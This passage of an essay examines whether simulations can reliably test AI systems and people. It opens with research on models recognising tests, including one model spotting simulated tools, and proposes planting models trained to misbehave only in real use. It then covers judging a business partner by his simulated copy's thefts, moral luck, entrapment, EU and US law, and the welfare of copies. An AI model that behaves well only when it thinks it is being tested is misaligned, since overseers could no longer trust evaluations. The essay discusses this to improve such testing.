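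The reply is currently convincing for everyday tasks, where developers have plenty of real examples to copy. It is much weaker for rare, high-stakes tasks. The institute's sabotage scenarios remained recognisable after a serious effort to disguise them, and GPT-6 Astra evidently recognised simulated tools that most models took to be real.

### Evidence that could settle it

Average accuracy at recognising tests can't settle whether the tests can be trusted. A model that had certain proof in 1% of real jobs and guessed in all the others would be right in only 50.5% of comparisons, well below the institute's 62%, yet it could still wait for that proof before behaving differently. Researchers should also ask models how sure they are, and check whether the transcripts they are most sure are real actually are. If even those judgements were no better than guesses over several generations of models,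 that would strongly support the reply. Evidence that models kept recognising a small group of real situations would support Kovařík and colleagues, however low the average accuracy.

It would also help to compare how an AI system behaves in a real situation and in a simulation of it. Reflection has begun something like this with Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems act on their own. Beam runs a real vending business in Reflection's New York office, where it sets prices and finds suppliers, but people have to approve its bank transfers. Andon Labs plans to turn selected moments into simulations that it can run many times. If Beam behaved the same way in these simulations as it had in the office, that would be direct evidence that simulation works for decisions of that size. It would be weaker evidence about what Beam would do with an opportunity to take the whole fund, which a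 company could not sensibly test for real.

For conduct that is too dangerous to allow, one team of researchers could train some models to misbehave only when they are confident that they are in real use, then mix these models with ordinary ones. A second team would try to find them without knowing how many there were. Success would show that a test can catch at least some models that hide misbehaviour during tests, though deliberately trained misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that a model developed by itself. If the second team failed despite knowing that any of the models might misbehave in real use, a clean result from an ordinary test would deserve very little trust.

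## Is it fair to judge people by what their simulations do?

If an AI model misbehaves in a test, its developer can retrain it or withhold it, and few people would call that unfair to the model. But a person whose simulation misbehaves may lose his livelihood without having done anything wrong. Suppose your prospective partner has never stolen anything, but his copy steals in 30 of 1,000 runs. Assume for now that the copy is faithful, so the 3% rate applies to him too.

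### Refusing him and blaming him

You don't owe him a partnership, so you could turn him away even for a trivial reason. Courts have to presume that a defendant is innocent because they can imprison him, but you are only deciding whom to trust with your money, and people already do that on evidence about character. If he told you that he would probably take money from the accounts if he were desperate, you would hesitate, even though he hadn't confessed to anything. The thirty simulated thefts are similar evidence, and perhaps better than his own opinion of himself.

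On the other hand, he is answerable for what he actually does, and the simulated thefts happened under pressures he may never face. He might also deliberately avoid them. A man who knows he can't control himself in a casino may give his wife his bank cards. He deserves credit for that, but a simulation that starts at the roulette table leaves it out. Refusing him also takes away his chance to prove the forecast wrong.

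Much of the conflict disappears once you separate precautions from blame. An insurer can charge a young driver more without accusing him of a crash, and you can ask for a second signature without thinking your business partner is a thief. But you would wrong him if you told others in your trade that he steals. The fact that he hasn't stolen anything is a strong reason not to blame him, but a weaker reason not to protect yourself.

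The argument from private choice also gets weaker as more people use the test. He can find another partner if only you refuse him, but if every bank and investor buys simulations from the same company, a single result shuts him out of business without a trial. Any flaw in his copy would then affect all of their decisions.

### Luck in what tempts you

In his 1979 essay "Moral Luck", the philosopher Thomas Nagel described a conflict in how people judge each other. They believe that nobody deserves blame for what he can't control, yet they blame people for acts that depended heavily on chance, such as the circumstances they happened to be in. Nagel's example is a man who became an officer in a concentration camp, but would have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power. We condemn him, but not a man who leads a quiet life in Argentina and would have become such an officer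 if he hadn't left Germany on business in 1930.

One advantage of simulation is that it can put a rich candidate and a poor one through the same crisis, whereas a clean record may only show that someone has never been short of money. A poor man who once took $200 from a till may turn out to be more honest than a rich man who has never needed the money.

Michael Zimmerman went further in "Taking Luck Seriously" (2002), arguing that two people who would freely make the same wrong choice are equally blameworthy, even if only one gets the opportunity. The one who gets it is to blame for more things, but not to a greater degree. If Zimmerman is right, your partner's simulated thefts count against him morally after all. But the same reasoning makes almost everyone guilty, since most people would probably do something terrible in some possible life. Nagel saw a related problem but offered no solution.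 A person's character also depends on luck, so if you remove everything the person didn't control, there may be nobody left to judge.

You can use a forecast to choose a partner without deciding whether the person deserves blame for what it predicts, because the forecast can be accurate either way.

### When the test creates the thief

Someone who tests a simulated person with a thousand temptations can make them as strong as he likes. Criminal courts deal with this problem in entrapment cases, where the police persuade someone to commit a crime and then prosecute him for it. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent more than two years sending a Nebraska farmer letters from invented organisations before he ordered illegal child pornography. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before agents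 first approached him. Courts in some American states instead ask whether the police used methods that would tempt an ordinary law-abiding person. In England, the House of Lords asked in *R v Looseley* (2001) whether the police had done more than offer an unexceptional opportunity to commit a crime.

One objection to entrapment is that the state shouldn't manufacture crimes and then punish people for them. That doesn't apply to your test, which has no real victim and leads to no sentence. But entrapment can also produce weak evidence about a person's character, and so can your test. If a simulated supplier begs, flatters and threatens your partner for two years until he takes a kickback, the result reflects the supplier's persistence more than your partner's character.

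With simulations, we can answer the courts' questions more directly than we can in a trial. To find out whether someone was already disposed to take kickbacks, we can rerun the scenario with a supplier who mentions the money once and drops the subject. To find out whether the temptation was excessive, we can put copies of people with long honest careers through the original scenario. If a third of them take the kickback, we should leave that scenario out when we judge him.

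### How many thefts are too many?

You can't demand a perfect score. Suppose an ordinary honest person would take the money in one of every 200 scenarios. The chance that his copy gets through a thousand independent runs without stealing is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A rule that rejects anyone who ever steals would therefore reject more than 99% of such people, and adding runs would make it stricter.

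A threshold should therefore depend on how other people do in the same scenarios, and on what you stand to gain or lose. Take the earlier deal, in which an honest partner earns you $25,000 and a dishonest one costs you $100,000. If the chance of fraud in one deal is 3%, trusting him without any safeguard is worth

0.97 × $25,000 − 0.03 × $100,000 = $21,250

on average. A partner with a 1% chance of fraud would be worth $23,750, and the deal stops being worthwhile only at 20%. Refusing him outright would be a costly way to avoid a risk that you could reduce with a second signature.

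Deciding by these figures protects only you, so it could lead you to refuse many honest people. The harm to each of them is easier to justify if you tell him which scenarios he failed and let him propose safeguards. He might offer his house as security, or ask you to keep a cash reserve so that the business never reaches the point where his copy stole.

### Who may simulate him?

Joon Sung Park, the lead researcher on the Stanford team that built twins of more than a thousand Americans, compares a twin to a person's genetic data. He argues that it should belong to the person it portrays, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*. Participants can see a log of every use of their twin and can withdraw it from all uses. Outside researchers have to apply for access and promise to protect privacy. In the Stanford HAI policy brief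 *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), the team also warns of harm to people's reputations and overreliance on the twins.

These rules suit volunteers in a study. They protect a prospective business partner less well, because he can withdraw his twin but can't make you forget what it did. He may also feel pressured to agree. Karnofsky expects that people would have to show others how biased they are, and the same applies to honesty, because once most candidates agree to a test, refusing looks suspicious. Suppose that 2% of candidates are fraudulent, and that 90% of the honest ones and half of the fraudulent ones agree. About nine in ten of those who refuse would then be honest people who wanted to keep their lives private.

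Simulating him also involves other people. His emails contain his brother's secrets, and a scan of his brain would contain everything he remembers about his former wife, who hasn't agreed to any of this.

You might reduce the intrusion by learning only the result. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes a hypothetical digital inspector that has full access to a private computer, reports whether a crime is taking place there, and then erases its memories of the inspection. A testing service could report how many thefts happened and under what conditions, then delete the rest. That would keep his medical history from you, but he would still have to trust the service.

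Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that an AI might violate someone's privacy "merely by thinking", if it could build an accurate model of his inner life from his public behaviour. On this view, the wrong lies in what the AI works out about him, even if every fact it used was public.

At least one company, Nyne, already sells simple simulations of named people. Its *Person Simulation* product takes an email address or a link to a social media profile and offers predictions of how that person would reply to any question. The company says its software searches dozens of public sources and answers within about 90 seconds. It recommends the product to negotiators and teams preparing for partnership talks, among others. In its product description, the company calls the replies preparation tools rather than definitive predictions, and doesn't mention asking the simulated person for permission. You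 could ask such a simulation whether it would keep a client's overpayment, but there is little reason to trust the answer, because even carefully built twins were bad at predicting how people handle money.

### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule close to the principle that people are answerable only for their acts. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict the risk that they will commit a crime. The Act's stated reason is that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* connects this to the presumption of innocence.

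Profiling here means any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict his reliability or behaviour. A digital twin that forecasts fraud fits that definition, and a brain emulation probably would too. The Act's examples of personal characteristics include a person's level of debt, which is what made the partner in an earlier example look dangerous.

The ban doesn't cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. If you had found forged invoices, you could use AI to help work out whether your partner was responsible. A simulated theft wouldn't count as one of these facts, because it isn't linked to any real crime.

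Whether the ban covers you at all is less certain. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* say that it can cover private firms, particularly those that:

- exercise public powers to prevent or prosecute crime
- act on behalf of the police
- have a legal duty to assess the risk of particular crimes, as banks do for money laundering

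By contrast, the guidelines allow a firm to profile customers to protect its own financial interests if it isn't trying to predict a specific crime and the risk of crime comes up only incidentally. Your test fits neither case, because you have no public role or legal duty but wrote a thousand scenarios specifically to find out whether he would commit fraud. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against running it, at least until a court has ruled on a similar case.

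The Act's separate ban on social scoring raises a related difficulty. The Commission says companies may still check customers for financial fraud using relevant data such as their transactions, provided that any bad treatment is justified by the fraudulent behaviour and proportionate to it. Your partner hasn't behaved fraudulently, so it is hard to say what treatment would be proportionate.

The guidelines don't settle these questions. The Commission's notice, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), describes them as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The bans took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. By about February 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover,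 whichever is higher.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, generally bars companies from making decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone by automated means alone. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly agreed to them. A service that automatically rejected anyone whose copy stole in more than 2% of runs could break this rule. Having a person read the result and make the final decision may not avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. A company that sold simulated fraud rates might therefore be making automated decisions too.

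*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes four Uber drivers who challenged the company after its systems flagged suspected fraud and it deactivated their accounts. In a related case, six drivers used their GDPR right of access to ask how Uber's systems affected their work, and in 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court ordered Uber to disclose some of that information. Your partner would need the same right of access to find out that you had told his copy about a gambling debt he never had.

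### Changes under discussion in Europe

These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would make automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), an Austrian employees' organisation that opposes the change. The digital rights network EDRi reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft by the member states dropped the proposal to weaken Article 22. The member states later announced their position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October, but it is not yet law. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

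The package could also make it easier to build a twin of someone without asking them. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) quotes an amendment that would let companies process personal data to develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", which doesn't require consent. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the member states approved a provision of this kind, and that the campaign group noyb says it would cover decades-old chats and people who were never a company's customers. Noyb is campaigning against the provision, so its reading may be the most alarming one. People would keep a right to object, but your partner couldn't use it if he didn't know about the twin.

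### American rules on background reports

The United States has no general ban on predicting crime from a profile. The nearest federal law is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which covers companies that gather or evaluate information about people and sell reports on them for purposes such as credit, insurance and employment. That information can include a person's character or reputation as well as their debts, so the law could cover a report on what a person's simulation did.

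An employer who wants such a report needs the applicant's written permission. Before rejecting him because of it, the employer must give him a copy and a summary of his rights. The company that sold the report must follow reasonable procedures to make it as accurate as possible, and must investigate if he disputes it. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said these duties could apply to algorithmic scores of workers. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the Act didn't change.

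The Act is less clear about business partners than about employees, and it mostly wouldn't apply if you built the simulation yourself from your dealings with a partner. Its remedies also work better for records than for forecasts. Someone can show that a conviction belongs to another person with the same name. Your partner could show that the simulation used the wrong debts or employment history, but he has no document to prove what he would do in a crisis.

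Congress has restricted lie detectors more severely. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 stops most private employers from using them on applicants and staff. One exception lets an employer test a worker it reasonably suspects of involvement in a specific theft or similar loss. Like the European exception, it requires suspicion about a real event, not just a general worry about someone's character.

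### What the runs might do to the copy

So far, we have considered only injustice to your partner. If his simulated copy is conscious, it experiences the thousand staged temptations and could be wronged too.

Karnofsky believes that sufficiently detailed simulations of people would be conscious, and gives two arguments in Cold Takes. In one, he imagines replacing a single neuron in his brain with an electronic device that sends exactly the same signals to its neighbours. His behaviour wouldn't change, even if someone then replaced the rest one at a time. If his experiences had faded along the way, he would presumably have noticed and said so, but saying so would be a change in behaviour. He concludes that the electronic brain would feel what he feels, and so would the same brain running as software.

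In his other argument, Karnofsky imagines talking to a digital copy of himself. The copy insists that it is conscious, even after learning that it is a simulation, just as he would. Since it reasons as he does from the same facts, he sees no rational basis for thinking it is mistaken.

A sceptic can reply that the copy would say the same things even if it felt nothing, because its designers built it to behave like the original person. The replacement argument is stronger, but it assumes that a device could do everything relevant that a neuron does. *Digital people* (Long, 2022) discusses an objection from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that the brain's fine chemical and biological details may be essential to how it functions, in which case silicon parts couldn't simply replace neurons. Whether the copies would be conscious is an open question, but even a low chance would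 matter because there are so many runs. If each of a thousand runs covers a five-year future, the copies live through 5,000 years in total. At a 10% chance that they are conscious, that is an expected 500 years of experience.

Bostrom and Shulman hold that accurate brain emulations would be conscious, and that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. If so, repeating a painful simulation causes more suffering, even if nothing in it changes. The most informative tests may also cause the most suffering. Oversampling insolvency, for example, raised the number of simulated crises from about 20 to 500. If each crisis lasts six months, the copies spend a total of 250 years facing ruin instead of about ten.

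It is unclear whether your partner could consent on his copies' behalf. If he agrees before the scan, every copy will remember agreeing, but the copies will face the debts and the deletion, and only he will get the partnership if they do well. The test also works best if the copies believe their situation is real, which is a reason not to tell them what is happening. In the most hopeful future that Karnofsky sketches, the law requires that digital people know what they are and forbids anyone to start them off in an environment that inflicts suffering on them. A realistic fraud test would break both rules. In Cold Takes, he warns that without protection for informed consent, experiments on digital people could lead to enormous abuse.

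Deleting the copies may also harm them. If a copy runs for one afternoon and regards the original as the same person, deleting it may be no worse for it than losing an afternoon's memories. That comparison is much less convincing if the copy has had five years of its own friendships and regrets. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the final state of advanced AI systems so that someone could revive them later, and suggest that it may be reasonable to spend around 0.1% as much on storage as on running the system. You could store the copies too, but this does very little for a copy that nobody ever revives.

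You can also run fewer tests. By the rule of three, 300 runs without fraud would still put the upper limit on his fraud rate at 1%, which is good enough for many deals, and would spare the copies 3,500 of the 5,000 years. Starting each run shortly before the decision to steal would spare them far more, but a copy can't feel the effect of two years in debt unless it has lived through them or has false memories of them. If making the simulated wife and auditor convincing meant emulating real people, you would also need to think about them.

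Digital twins seem to avoid nearly all of this, since the language model is trying to "role-play" the person, as Park puts it. Bostrom and Shulman think a contented digital actor could acceptably play a character in pain, as human actors do, unless the acting is so thorough that it creates a mind inside the actor that really suffers. Today's twins don't appear to come close to that, since they fall back on the model's default behaviour whenever they run out of material about the person. The model might still have experiences or interests of its own, and Bostrom and Shulman consider it unclear whether present AI systems are conscious to some degree. Even if they are, there is little reason to think that writing a bankrupt man's emails makes a model feel his fear.
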